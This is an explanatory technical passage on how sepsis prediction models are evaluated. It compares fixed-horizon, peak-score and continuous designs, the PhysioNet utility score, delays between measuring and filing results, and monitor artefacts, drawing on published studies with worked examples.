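Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, taken a set number of hours before onset, such as six. It measures how well the model distinguishes patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not at that point, but a hospital could run a model this way only if it already knew when sepsis would begin.

Peak-score evaluation, the usual form of encounter-level evaluation, uses only each patient's highest score during the stay or, for a patient who develops sepsis, the highest before onset. It assumes that staff get at most one alert per patient, when the score first passes the threshold, and it ignores how early that alert comes.

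Continuous evaluation, also called prediction-level evaluation, keeps every score and labels it positive if sepsis begins within the prediction horizon. It assumes that staff may look at a patient at any hour and treat the current score as a new prediction.

Two invented patients, whom the model scores every four hours, show how the designs differ. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 24, and patient B goes home at hour 24 without it.

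| Hours since admission | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A (sepsis) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Patient B (no sepsis) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Suppose the horizon is eight hours and the alert threshold is 0.10. A fixed-horizon test uses only the scores at hour 16, which are 0.15 for A and 0.07 for B. The AUROC is 1, and the single alert is correct. A peak-score test uses each patient's highest score, which is 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B. The AUROC is still 1, but both patients pass the threshold, so the PPV is 50%. A continuous test uses all ten scores. Only A's last two are positive, and they are higher than the eight negative scores in 14 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Five scores pass the threshold and two of them are correct, so the PPV is 40%.

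In real data the PPV falls much further, because positive hours are rare even among patients who develop sepsis. If 10% of patients develop it, each patient contributes 48 hourly scores and the horizon is six hours, then only 0.10 × 6/48, or 1.25%, of the scores are positive. The example model in the first section had a PPV of 37% at a prevalence of 10%. At 1.25%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be 6%. A real model's sensitivity and specificity per score differ from those per patient, but the lower prevalence still reduces its PPV.

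### Counting back from a known onset

A fixed-horizon test runs the model a set number of hours before the onset of sepsis. A live system cannot choose that time, because at 08:00 nobody on the unit knows that a patient will meet the definition of sepsis at 14:00. Patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from, so many researchers use the end of the stay instead. The test then compares patients who are about to develop sepsis with patients who are usually well enough to leave.

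Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured how much this inflates a model's apparent performance. They used about 49,000 adult admissions from MIMIC-III and predicted two outcomes other than sepsis: death in hospital, and a potassium result below 3.5 mmol/L within the next 12 hours. In one version, they made predictions 24 hours before death or discharge, or 12 hours before each potassium test. In the other, they made predictions at regular intervals from admission, regardless of what happened later.

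When Sherman and colleagues counted back from the event to choose both training and test data, their models reached an AUROC of 0.963 for death and 0.897 for low potassium. On realistic test sets that started from admission, the same models reached only 0.831 and 0.740, while models trained from admission reached 0.882 and 0.829. Counting back had therefore made the test misleading and the model worse. Sherman and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes use the time of the event to choose training examples, but insist that the test must not depend on it.

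The error can be hard to spot in a published paper, but one clue is an input that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. Sherman and colleagues cite a sepsis risk tool for intensive care that used the patient's total length of stay, which is known only when the patient leaves.

More recent work still has milder versions of the problem. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* describes the SEPSI Score, a model for inpatients in all departments of one French hospital. The researchers took data windows at the onset of sepsis for septic patients and at random times for everyone else. They acknowledge that this favoured the model, since a window at onset contains the strongest signs of illness and a random one usually does not.

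### Long stays and high peaks

Peak-score evaluation can choose a score for a patient without sepsis, who has no time of onset, but it is sensitive to how long each patient stays. If such a patient has a 1% chance of passing the threshold each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%, over one day and 1 − 0.99^168, or 82%, over a week. Real scores are similar from one hour to the next, so the chance rises more slowly than this, but a longer stay still gives more opportunities for a high score to occur at random.

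The effect on the AUROC depends on which patients have more scores. In many intensive-care datasets, a septic patient's scores stop at onset, often within the first day or two, while other patients are scored until discharge. The extra scores inflate the peaks of patients without sepsis, so the model looks worse than it is. If patients without sepsis leave quickly, as most visitors to an emergency department do, the model looks better than it is.

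Onset matching is the usual correction. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, randomly pair each patient without sepsis with a septic patient whose onset came no later than the end of the non-septic patient's stay, then cut the non-septic patient's record at the hour of that onset. For example, if a patient without sepsis stayed 90 hours and the paired septic patient had an onset at hour 30, the test uses only the first 30 hours of both records. Both groups then have records of similar length, counted from admission.

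Matching also removes hours that a live system would have to score, including the quiet hours before discharge. Do and colleagues consider matching essential for peak-score tests but prefer continuous evaluation without it, because hospitals monitor patients until they leave. Including the quiet hours makes the task easier, but a real system could also raise false alarms during them. The matched figure better shows how the model handles the difficult patients, those still ill enough to need intensive care.

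A few long stays can dominate a continuous evaluation, because a patient who stays a week contributes seven times as many hourly scores as one who stays a day. Do and colleagues therefore give each score less weight the more scores its patient has. The same imbalance affects training. When Sherman and colleagues drew six examples from every admission instead of using every example, the AUROC of their model for predicting death rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

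### The same model in Boston and Berlin

Do and colleagues compared the three designs on one model, a temporal convolutional network, which is a type of neural network that reads measurements in time order. They had trained it to estimate every hour the risk of sepsis in the next six hours, using MIMIC-IV, in which 5.6% of 67,056 stays were septic. They then applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2012 and 2021, of which 4,134 (10.3%) were septic.

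| Design | AUROC on MIMIC-IV | Change with onset matching | AUROC in Berlin | Change with onset matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score, six-hour horizon | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | minimal |
| One score, six hours before onset | slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.61 | minimal |
| Peak score of the stay | below 0.84 | +0.04 | about 0.67 | +0.08 |

The fixed-horizon test gave the highest AUROC of the designs on the Boston data and the lowest on the Berlin data, so no general correction can convert a result from one design into another. The large drop from matching in Boston fits the explanation that, without matching, the model gained much of its fixed-horizon AUROC from patients who were about to go home.

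Matching also reduces the model's apparent loss of performance at a new hospital. Under continuous evaluation, performance fell by 0.17 between Boston and Berlin without matching but by only 0.11 with it, so about a third of the apparent loss disappears once the test excludes the later hours of patients without sepsis. Some of the rest may come from the labels. The Berlin data contained no blood cultures, so Do and colleagues used at least three days of antibiotics as the sign of suspected infection, and a patient could meet that rule without having had a culture.

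The prediction horizon also affects the results. On the Boston data, shortening it from six hours to one raised the AUROC under continuous evaluation from 0.84 to 0.87, because sepsis is easiest to detect just before onset. Do and colleagues also lengthened it to 100 hours as a check. No model should be able to predict sepsis four days ahead, so a good result at that horizon suggests that the model has learnt something else, such as general frailty or local record-keeping habits. In Berlin the AUROC fell towards chance at long horizons, as it should, but on the Boston data it stayed well above chance. Some of the model's success at its home hospital may therefore have little to do with sepsis.

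Continuous evaluation can also estimate how often a model would raise alarms. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis, the model produced 0.25 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis in the Boston data and 0.55 in Berlin. The Berlin rate means 11 false alarms an hour in a unit with 20 such patients. When Do and colleagues silenced a patient's alarms for four hours after each one, the Berlin rate fell to 0.14 per patient, or about three an hour for the unit. They call such rates plausible for intensive care but don't claim that staff would accept them.

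### One score per patient or every prediction

A hospital choosing a commercial product will usually see results per patient. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model both ways on the same stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in and around Boston. They used the general version, which had not been trained on local patients, and staff did not see the scores. The 31,951 hospitalisations, from August to October 2024, covered emergency and inpatient care, not intensive care specifically. Sepsis, which they defined with qSOFA, occurred in 1,049 of them (3.3%).

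The per-patient analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay. The per-prediction analysis started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. At each step, it used the patient's highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
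|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | about 6 | 24 |

The patient-level design measures sensitivity over an eight-hour window and specificity over an entire stay, so the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician faces. It also leaves out false alerts that a septic patient triggered more than eight hours before onset. Using the peak score from the whole stay should count against the model when patients without sepsis stay long, as in Berlin. At Tufts, however, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which left few chances for a false alert, while the septic patients had a median stay of 6.8 days.

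Age may have helped in the same way. The patient-level AUROC was 0.87 among patients under 34 and 0.75 among those over 69. The over-69s had the highest rate of sepsis, at 7%, and the model flagged about a third of those who did not develop it. An average over all ages therefore does not show that the model performs worse in the group most like intensive-care patients.

Other studies of the same model found a much smaller gap between the two analyses. Wong and colleagues reported 0.82–0.92 per patient and 0.75–0.85 per prediction across four health systems, with a 12-hour horizon. Dutta and colleagues, who trained the model locally, found 0.89 and 0.84. Local training probably explains part of the difference from Tufts, and Tuttle and colleagues expect it would have improved their results.

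The way the AUROC was calculated may explain another part. Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and then averaged them, comparing patients only at the same point in their stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours passed the threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. Pooling all hours raises the AUROC of a model that scores new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, but that doesn't help a nurse decide which of several new arrivals to see first.

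Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting, in which the system suppresses further alerts on a patient for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early alerts on patients who later developed sepsis blocked alerts that would have come nearer to onset. For example, if a patient's score passes the threshold ten hours before onset, an eight-hour horizon counts that alert as false, and muting prevents another until two hours before onset. The model is then scored as failing for most of the period that matters, even though the early alert might have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. The AUROC of 0.53 therefore probably understates how useful the alerts would be, but the drop shows that hospitals need to test a model together with its muting rule.

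In the Tufts analysis, successful alerts also gave little warning. The model flagged 62% of the septic patients before onset, with a median lead time of two hours among those flagged.

### Scoring an alert by its timing

Under continuous evaluation, a correct score one hour before onset counts as much as one six hours before. The organisers of the 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual competition to build open-source software for medical data, designed a measure that takes timing into account (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*). Competitors received intensive-care records from two US hospital systems, and the organisers kept records from a third system for the final test. Each algorithm had to make a yes-or-no prediction of sepsis for every hour of every stay, using only the data up to that hour. The 104 teams submitted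 853 entries.

Each answer earns or loses points, and a positive answer counts as an alert. The variable h is the number of hours until sepsis begins, and is negative afterward.

| Patient and time | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| Sepsis, 12 to 6 hours before | (12 − h)/6 | 0 |
| Sepsis, from 6 hours before to 3 hours after | (h + 3)/9 | −2(6 − h)/9 |
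| No sepsis, at any time | −0.05 | 0 |

An alert earns the most, one point, exactly six hours before onset. Silence costs nothing until then, but the penalty grows steadily to two points three hours after onset. A later modelling study that reused the measure, *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), gives the same maximum penalties of 0.05 for a false or very early alert and 2 for late detection. The final utility score is

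U = (U_total − U_none) / (U_best − U_none)

where U_total is the algorithm's sum of points over all hours and patients, U_none is the sum for an algorithm that never alerts, and U_best is the highest possible sum. A perfect algorithm scores 1 and a silent one scores 0. An algorithm that does worse than silence has a negative score.

The patient from the first section had sepsis onset at 14:00. Suppose the model gives one stray alert for this patient at 01:00, then alerts every hour from 10:00 until the record ends at 17:00.

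| Time | Hours before onset | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 13 | alert | −0.05 |
| 02:00 to 08:00 | 12 to 6 | no alert | 0 |
| 09:00 | 5 | no alert | −0.22 |
| 10:00 to 17:00 | 4 before to 3 after | alert every hour | 0.78 + 0.67 + 0.56 + 0.44 + 0.33 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0 = 3.11 |

The total is 2.84. A model that never raised an alert would have lost 10 points on this patient, and a perfect one would have gained 7.5. If this were the only patient in the test, the utility score would be (2.84 + 10) / (7.5 + 10), or 0.73. The researcher's version of the record would also have triggered an alert at 09:00, which would raise the score to 0.80.

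Now suppose the model had sent only the 01:00 and 10:00 alerts, because a nurse responded to the second and the system muted the rest. The score falls to 0.07, since every hour without an alert from 11:00 onwards counts as a miss. The measure thus rewards a model for repeating alerts after staff already know. It is better suited to comparing algorithms than alert systems.

The weights also allow many false alarms. For this patient, a perfect model scores 17.5 points more than one that never alerts, which equals the penalty for 350 false hourly alerts. The challenge's public data had about 13 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. A model that detected every case perfectly could therefore raise false alerts for about 27 hours on each patient without sepsis before it scored lower than a model that never alerts.

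Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019) describe this result in their sixth-place entry in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*. At the threshold that gave the best utility score on their evaluation data, the model alerted at some point on 45% of the patients without sepsis. The median first alert on a septic patient came 27 hours before onset, far too early by the challenge's standard. Hammoud and colleagues attribute this to the utility score's weights. A prediction at the hour of onset counts 33 times as much as one more than 12 hours earlier, so the model gets a better utility score by keeping its risk scores high for a long time to be sure of covering the hours that matter. Reyna and colleagues say that any hospital can change the weights and times to fit its priorities.

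The utility score did reveal a weakness that the AUROC missed. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, the conference report on the challenge, gives the five leading teams utility scores between 0.40 and 0.43 at the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, and between −0.04 and −0.16 at the third. Any of them would have scored higher there by never alerting. Teams with a higher AUROC at one of the first two systems also tended to have a higher one at the third, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94. For the utility scores, the correlations were close to zero. This is probably because the utility score, unlike the AUROC, depends on a threshold, and the thresholds that teams had chosen elsewhere did not suit the third system's patients.

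### How published studies test their models

Most published AUROCs come from easier tests than live use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, examined 91 studies of sepsis models that update their predictions in real time. Full-window validation uses the scores from the whole stay instead of a few chosen hours. Only 54.9% of the studies used it and reported both a measure of the model's ranking, such as AUROC, and a measure of its results for patients, such as the utility score.

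| Test | Median result |
|---|---|
| AUROC six hours before onset | 0.886 |
| AUROC 12 hours before onset | 0.861 |
| AUROC over the full window, on outside data | 0.783 |
| Utility score, on the developers' own data | 0.381 |
| Utility score, on outside data | −0.164 |

The first three rows combine two changes, from selected hours to the full window and from familiar data to outside data, so they don't show how much each contributed. The medians also come from different sets of studies, and the models tested on outside data may not be typical. Even so, the median model in the last row did worse than one that never alerts. When Wang and colleagues required a good result on both the AUROC and the utility score, only 18.7% of the studies had a model that qualified.

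A more recent meta-analysis, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, found that most studies were still retrospective and that many used the same public datasets. The prediction interval around its pooled AUROC was too wide to give much indication of how a model would perform in a new hospital. The meta-analysis recommends that developers report the alert threshold and lead time along with the AUROC, because hospitals need them to estimate how many alerts staff will receive and how much warning the alerts will give.

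## Delays between measurement and availability to the model

A continuous evaluation scores every hour of a stay, as a live system does, but it can still give the model values before any hospital system would have had them. Each value has a measurement time, when someone drew the sample or took the reading, and a filing time, when the value became readable in the patient's record. Data latency is the time between the two, plus any wait before the model reads the value. In the first section's lactate example, this latency delayed the alert by an hour.

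### From blood sample to score

A nurse draws the blood and someone takes it to the laboratory, where an analyser measures it. The laboratory's computer system files the result and sends it through an interface to the patient's record, and the model uses it at the next scoring run. Albu and colleagues point out that one result can go through several versions, from a preliminary value to a biologist's final validation. The value rarely changes between versions, but the recorded time may be that of the last one.

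Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MILM*, measured the delay up to filing in the first 24 hours of 3,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They included only stays with at least 64 laboratory results and two to six radiology reports in that time, so the patients were closely monitored.

| Test or report | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| White-cell count | 32 minutes | 38 minutes |
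| Platelets | 33 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Creatinine | 65 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Vancomycin (an antibiotic's level in the blood) | 95 minutes | 139 minutes |
| Radiology report | 3.2 hours | 5.7 hours |

Platelets and creatinine both count towards the SOFA score. The means are higher than the medians because some results take far longer than usual. The four minutes for haemoglobin probably reflect small analysers in or near the unit, while most of the other samples went to the central laboratory.

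Lactate can be measured near the patient or in the central laboratory. *The accuracy and timeliness of a Point Of Care lactate measurement* (2015) reports how long the test took for patients with sepsis at two UK hospitals. The median time from drawing blood to getting a result was 5 minutes on a handheld device and 10 or 11 minutes on a blood-gas analyser. A fault in one make of analyser meant that nurses had to send the last 18 samples to the central laboratory, where the median wait was 133 minutes. A model that relies on lactate could therefore lose about two hours of warning when an analyser breaks down.

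Waits of an hour or more are common elsewhere too. In *The Clinical Need for New Diagnostics*, a 2020 survey of UK hospital staff, 45% of the trainee doctors said blood counts and chemistry came back within about an hour, and 43% said one to two hours. Nearly half put the usual wait for a blood culture at 48 to 72 hours. *Position paper of DGKL and DIVI on requirements for laboratory services* (2024), from the German societies for laboratory medicine and intensive care, sets maximum times of 15 minutes, 60 minutes or four hours, depending on urgency.

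Once the result is on file, the remaining delay depends on the software. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (Jiao and Kannampallil, 2024) measured this delay in operating rooms at four St. Louis hospitals between October 2022 and November 2023. The system copied new data and updated its predictions every minute, and on average it used a value 2.7 to 3.3 minutes after someone entered it. Most sepsis models run less often. A result that arrives at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between runs, which is 30 minutes for an hourly score and seven or eight minutes for one that runs every 15 minutes, as version 2 of the Epic model does.

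For a creatinine result in Boston, these steps would add up to about 75 minutes: 65 to file, 3 for the interface and 7 or 8 for the next run. That is about a fifth of a six-hour prediction horizon, though the total is a rough guide because the figures come from different hospitals and systems.

### Vital signs and backdating

An intensive-care monitor measures heart rate and blood pressure continuously, but in many units a reading enters the record only when a nurse confirms it. A nurse who is busy with a deteriorating patient may chart several readings together later, giving each the time it was taken. This backdating makes the clinical record more accurate, but a researcher may then see a reading marked 10:30 that did not enter the record until 12:00.

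*Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* (Han, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) measured the charting delay in 2020 on a general ward of a Korean cancer hospital. When nurses typed in the readings by hand, the average time from measurement to record was 44.7 minutes. After the ward introduced devices that sent blood pressure, pulse and temperature straight to the record, the average was 4.3 minutes. The two groups of patients came from different months, but differences between the patients are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

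In the same study, when a patient on the hand-charted ward needed the hospital's rapid response team, the team examined the patient 41.8 minutes after the measurement on average, slightly sooner than the average reading reached the record. The two averages cover different patients, but the result is plausible because ward staff could call the team directly as soon as they took a worrying blood pressure, while a model has to wait until the nurse has charted it.

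The ward figure probably doesn't apply to intensive care, where each nurse has fewer patients and takes readings far more often. MIMIC-IV stores both times for bedside readings as well as laboratory results, so researchers could measure the charting delay in intensive care. Chung and colleagues reported delays only for laboratory tests and radiology reports.

### How training data run ahead of the record

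MIMIC-IV stores the measurement time in charttime and the filing time in storetime, the fields shown in the first section. Researchers usually build their tables on the measurement time because it best reflects the patient's condition. The following invented example shows how this affects an alert. The model runs every hour on the hour, and it needs both the creatinine result and the vital signs to cross its threshold.

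| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | Nurse draws blood for creatinine |
| 10:30 | Nurse takes vital signs |
| 11:25 | Laboratory files the creatinine result |
| 12:00 | Nurse charts the 10:30 vital signs, just before the hourly run |
| 13:00 | Onset of sepsis |

If the researcher arranges values by measurement time, both values are in the table by 11:00, and the model alerts then, two hours before onset at 13:00. On the ward, neither value is available for the 11:00 run, so the model alerts at 12:00, one hour before onset. If the nurse had charted the vital signs at 12:05, the hourly model would not have alerted until 13:00, the time of onset. A model that ran every 15 minutes would have alerted at 12:15.

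Averaging readings over whole hours can make the error worse. Suppose the researcher averages all readings from 10:00 to 10:59 and stores the results in the row for 10:00. The model then alerts at 10:00, three hours before onset and five minutes before the nurse draws the blood. Storing the averages in the row for 11:00 would fix this part of the problem but not the part caused by the filing delay.

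| How the researcher places the values | Alert | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-hour average, stored under the start of the hour | 10:00 | 3 hours |
| Measurement time | 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Filing time, as on the ward | 12:00 | 1 hour |

A study could report nearly the same AUROC for the methods in the last two rows, even though the filing delay halves the warning time. With a six-hour horizon, the hourly scores from 07:00 to 12:00 all count as positives, and the delay changes only the 11:00 score. A doctor who checked the laboratory results at 11:25 and spoke to the nurse would still have been 35 minutes ahead of the model.

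Time-blocking can bring in later data, as one published model shows. Sankaranarayanan, Balan and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning*, predicted whether patients at the Mayo Clinic would die within 21 days of a positive COVID-19 test. They took the lowest and highest reading of each vital sign on each calendar day and attached them to every laboratory result from that day. A result from 08:00 could come with a fever that began at 20:00. Their main model made one prediction from data up to 72 hours after the positive test, so only the last day's readings could come from after that cutoff. In a model that scored patients every hour, the same method would affect most of the scores.

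Blood cultures carry the greatest risk. Albu and colleagues note that a positive result often reaches the laboratory's system more than a day after the blood is drawn. If a researcher dates the positive result to the time of the draw, the model receives it a day early, and the result bears directly on the question the model is supposed to help answer.

Albu and colleagues recommend using the filing time for a model's inputs and the sampling time for the outcome label. The sampling time is right for the label because the label describes when the patient became ill. Lead time is then measured from the sampling time. If a creatinine sample drawn at 13:00 sets the onset and the laboratory files the result at 14:05, an alert at 13:30 counts as late, even though no one could yet have read that result.

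### Temporal shift and infrastructure shift

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy a model loses between a research database and a live feed. The model predicts a bowel infection, *Clostridioides difficile*, rather than sepsis. Each day it estimates how likely an adult inpatient at the University of Michigan is to test positive for the infection, which patients often catch in hospital. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

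The performance gap is the difference between a model's result on past records and its result in live use. Ötles and colleagues split it into two parts. Temporal shift comes from changes in patients and care between the two periods. Infrastructure shift comes from differences in how the two computer systems extract and process the data. To separate them, they first ran the model live from July 2020 to June 2021, without showing its scores to staff. They later extracted the same patients and days from the research database and ran the model again. With P for a performance measure such as AUROC:

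gap = P(research data, 2019–20) − P(live data, 2020–21)

temporal shift = P(research data, 2019–20) − P(research data, 2020–21)

infrastructure shift = P(research data, 2020–21) − P(live data, 2020–21)

The research result for 2020–21 cancels out when the two shifts are added, so they sum to the gap.

| Data | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
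| Research database, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC gap is 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011. Temporal shift contributes −0.005, meaning that the later year was slightly easier to predict. Infrastructure shift, the change of data source, contributes 0.016, which is more than the whole gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. The two years fall on either side of the start of the pandemic, which Ötles and colleagues think made these infections easier to predict, so another pair of years could give a different temporal shift.

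The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, shows the opposite pattern. Lower is better, and most of the deterioration, from 0.163 to 0.186, came with the change of year. Ötles and colleagues describe the calibration as fair, which seems generous. About 0.7% of the patients became infected, so a forecast of 0.7% for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's risk scores could rank patients but were much too high to serve as probabilities.

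Some of the infrastructure shift had little to do with late results. The live feed used different tables than the research database did, and 20% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the two on more than 1% of patient-days. The feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. In 46 stays, the model's highest score differed by 0.5 or more between the two sources, and 41 of those stays included many days when the feed had not run.

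To find out which inputs mattered, Ötles and colleagues took data from the first half of the live period and replaced one group of live values at a time with the research version. The AUROC on live data was 0.769.

| Inputs replaced with the research version | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medication in the previous 90 days | +0.018 |
| Medication during this stay | +0.005 |
| Location in the hospital | +0.003 |
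| Laboratory results | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | −0.003 |

The study detected no effect from late laboratory results or vital signs. Medication history mattered most, because the research database received new data a day to a week late. The team had to fill in the most recent part of each patient's history from the live tables, and the two sources didn't match.

These findings don't carry over easily to sepsis alerts. The Michigan model produced one score a day for risk over the rest of the stay, and its feed could be up to eight hours behind because nurses may chart non-urgent readings at any point in a shift. A creatinine result that arrives an hour late hardly matters for such a score. A sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes and looks a few hours ahead depends much more on the newest values. The method of splitting the gap would work just as well for sepsis if the hospital kept the live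 scores and later extracted the same stays.

Some studies that call their tests prospective do not measure infrastructure shift. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.938 in development and 0.901 in a "prospective" group, patients who tested positive between mid-December 2020 and late January 2021. The data for both groups came from the same retrospective collection and used the time of sampling. The test therefore covers a later period but doesn't show how the model would perform when results had not yet arrived.

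### Tests that withhold pending results

Two studies from 2026 used the timestamps in MIMIC-IV to estimate the cost of waiting for results. Neither predicts sepsis.

Chung and colleagues adapted a language model to read a list of laboratory results and radiology reports from the first 24 hours of intensive care. It predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and whether the stay would be short (the patient survived and left the unit within 96 hours). In the usual test, the model received everything sampled in the 24 hours. In the stricter test, they withheld any value that the hospital had not filed by then, either by deleting the pending entry or by keeping the test's name and time without its value.

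| What the model received | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, short stay |
|---|---|---|
| All values, by measurement time | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Pending entries deleted | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| Pending entries listed without values | 0.803 | 0.771 |

The losses were between 0.01 and 0.02, and the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.002 to 0.008. On average, 3.3% of laboratory results were pending, compared with 13.5% of radiology reports. Chung and colleagues think the late reports explain why their model lost more performance than some of the others they tested. Most models that used only laboratory results lost less than 0.01 in predicting death, and one improved.

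Delays could harm an hourly sepsis score more than predictions of death or length of stay, which also depend on much that is already clear after a day in intensive care, such as the severity of the original illness. Pending results are usually a small share of a whole day's data, but they are nearly always the newest and may include the first sign that a patient is getting worse. In a few of the stays, 10% to 30% of the data were pending.

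Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, studied 154,834 emergency-department visits that ended in admission to the same Boston hospital. The median filing delay was 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports. Their language model lists diagnoses based on what is on record at admission. Sepsis is one of many diagnoses it can list, and it gives no running risk score.

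When Li and colleagues switched from measurement time to filing time, they removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results. This changed the model's inputs for about a quarter of the visits and its answers for 11.7%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. Laboratory delays could have had little effect here, because only 16% of the visits had any laboratory results measured before admission.

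### Ways to reduce or allow for the delay

Training on filing time makes the table match what the model will receive. In the worked example, testing would show the alert at 12:00, and the model could learn to give more weight to values that arrive quickly, but the alert would come no earlier. This remedy depends on timestamps that many databases lack. Chung and colleagues could not run their test on eICU, which has no equivalent pair of times. Where MIMIC-IV lacked a filing time, they had to assume that the result had arrived at once. If the stored time is that of the final validation, the table will show results as available slightly too late, because staff could already read the preliminary value.

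Filing times also can't restore values that someone has since changed. Ötles and colleagues found that medication start and end dates could change with the treatment plan, and that the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. They replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or alter, with records of doses given, which arrive later but change less. They would also like hospital databases to keep every past version of each record.

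A developer can get close to that by saving the live feed and training on it. Jiao and Kannampallil trained their model on 27,028 anaesthetic records from the same live feed that would later supply it, and its accuracy did not measurably decline over the next ten months. This removes most of the infrastructure shift from the start, but it requires months of stored data and restricts the model to what the feed contains. Their feed captured only 74% of the operations and did not include the surgeon's identity, which their earlier model had used.

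Another option is to indicate in the model's input that a result is pending. In Chung and colleagues' test, this recovered about half of the lost performance in predicting death but made predictions of short stays slightly worse. Their model had never trained on a mixture of complete and pending entries, and doing so might improve the results. For sepsis, though, a pending lactate test could improve the model's score merely by revealing that the doctor suspects sepsis.

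The hospital could also delay the score until the results are in. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that a model trained on sampling times makes late predictions if it waits, and may make biased ones if it runs on time and treats pending results as missing. In the worked example, waiting would not help, since the last value arrives at 12:00 either way. It would delay the alert for any patient whose early results were already alarming. Running the model whenever a new value arrives, instead of on a timer, avoids both that delay and the wait for the next run.

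The remaining option is to shorten the delay. Han and colleagues' wireless devices saved about 40 minutes per set of vital signs, though nurses still entered the breathing rate by hand, which both qSOFA and SIRS use. Bedside analysers can shorten the delay for blood tests. *An Evaluation of a Point-of-Care GEM Premier ChemSTAT Analyzer* (2024) found that creatinine results for emergency patients who needed a CT scan arrived a median of 38 minutes sooner than those from the central laboratory.

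Faster data can differ from the data used to train the model. In the UK lactate study, the handheld device read on average 0.12 mmol/L lower than one hospital's blood-gas analyser and 0.53 mmol/L lower than the other's. The second difference is large enough to move some patients across the 2 mmol/L limit used in septic shock. A monitor that writes directly to the record will also pass on readings that a nurse would have rejected, such as a blood pressure taken while the patient was moving. A hospital that installs such a feed would need to retest the model on the unconfirmed readings, because they could cause false alerts.

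## Missing and irregular measurements in live data

Researchers train a model on an hourly table with a value in every cell, but intensive care doesn't produce data in that form. Bedside monitors measure continuously, and some of their readings are wrong. Laboratory tests come hours apart. Most of the gaps in a live table exist because nobody took the measurement, and a few because the laboratory hasn't filed the result yet. Developers have to decide how the model handles these gaps, and their decision affects which patients trigger an alert.

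### Monitor readings and hourly medians

Some live readings are artefacts, meaning they don't reflect the patient's condition. They can occur when a sensor slips off a finger, a patient rolls onto the blood-pressure cuff, or a nurse flushes an arterial line. In *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015) recorded vital signs every 20 seconds in a 24-bed step-down unit, which takes patients who are not ill enough for intensive care. An alert required readings outside set limits for 80% of a five-minute window, so brief spikes didn't count. Even so, 25 of the 157 breathing-rate alerts that four experts could classify were artefacts. The *36th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2016) includes a later test by the same group on 2,057 admissions. A filter removed an estimated 94% of artefact alarm time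 and 31% of all alarm time, which implies that artefacts caused about a third of all alarm time.

Researchers can't reliably remove artefacts after the data are recorded. Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues (2020), in *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, had two assistants watch operations and mark false blood-pressure readings as they happened. A third person, who had not been in the room, then marked the same recordings. According to the review *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?*, this person found only 32% of the artefacts the assistants had marked, and machine-learning methods did no better.

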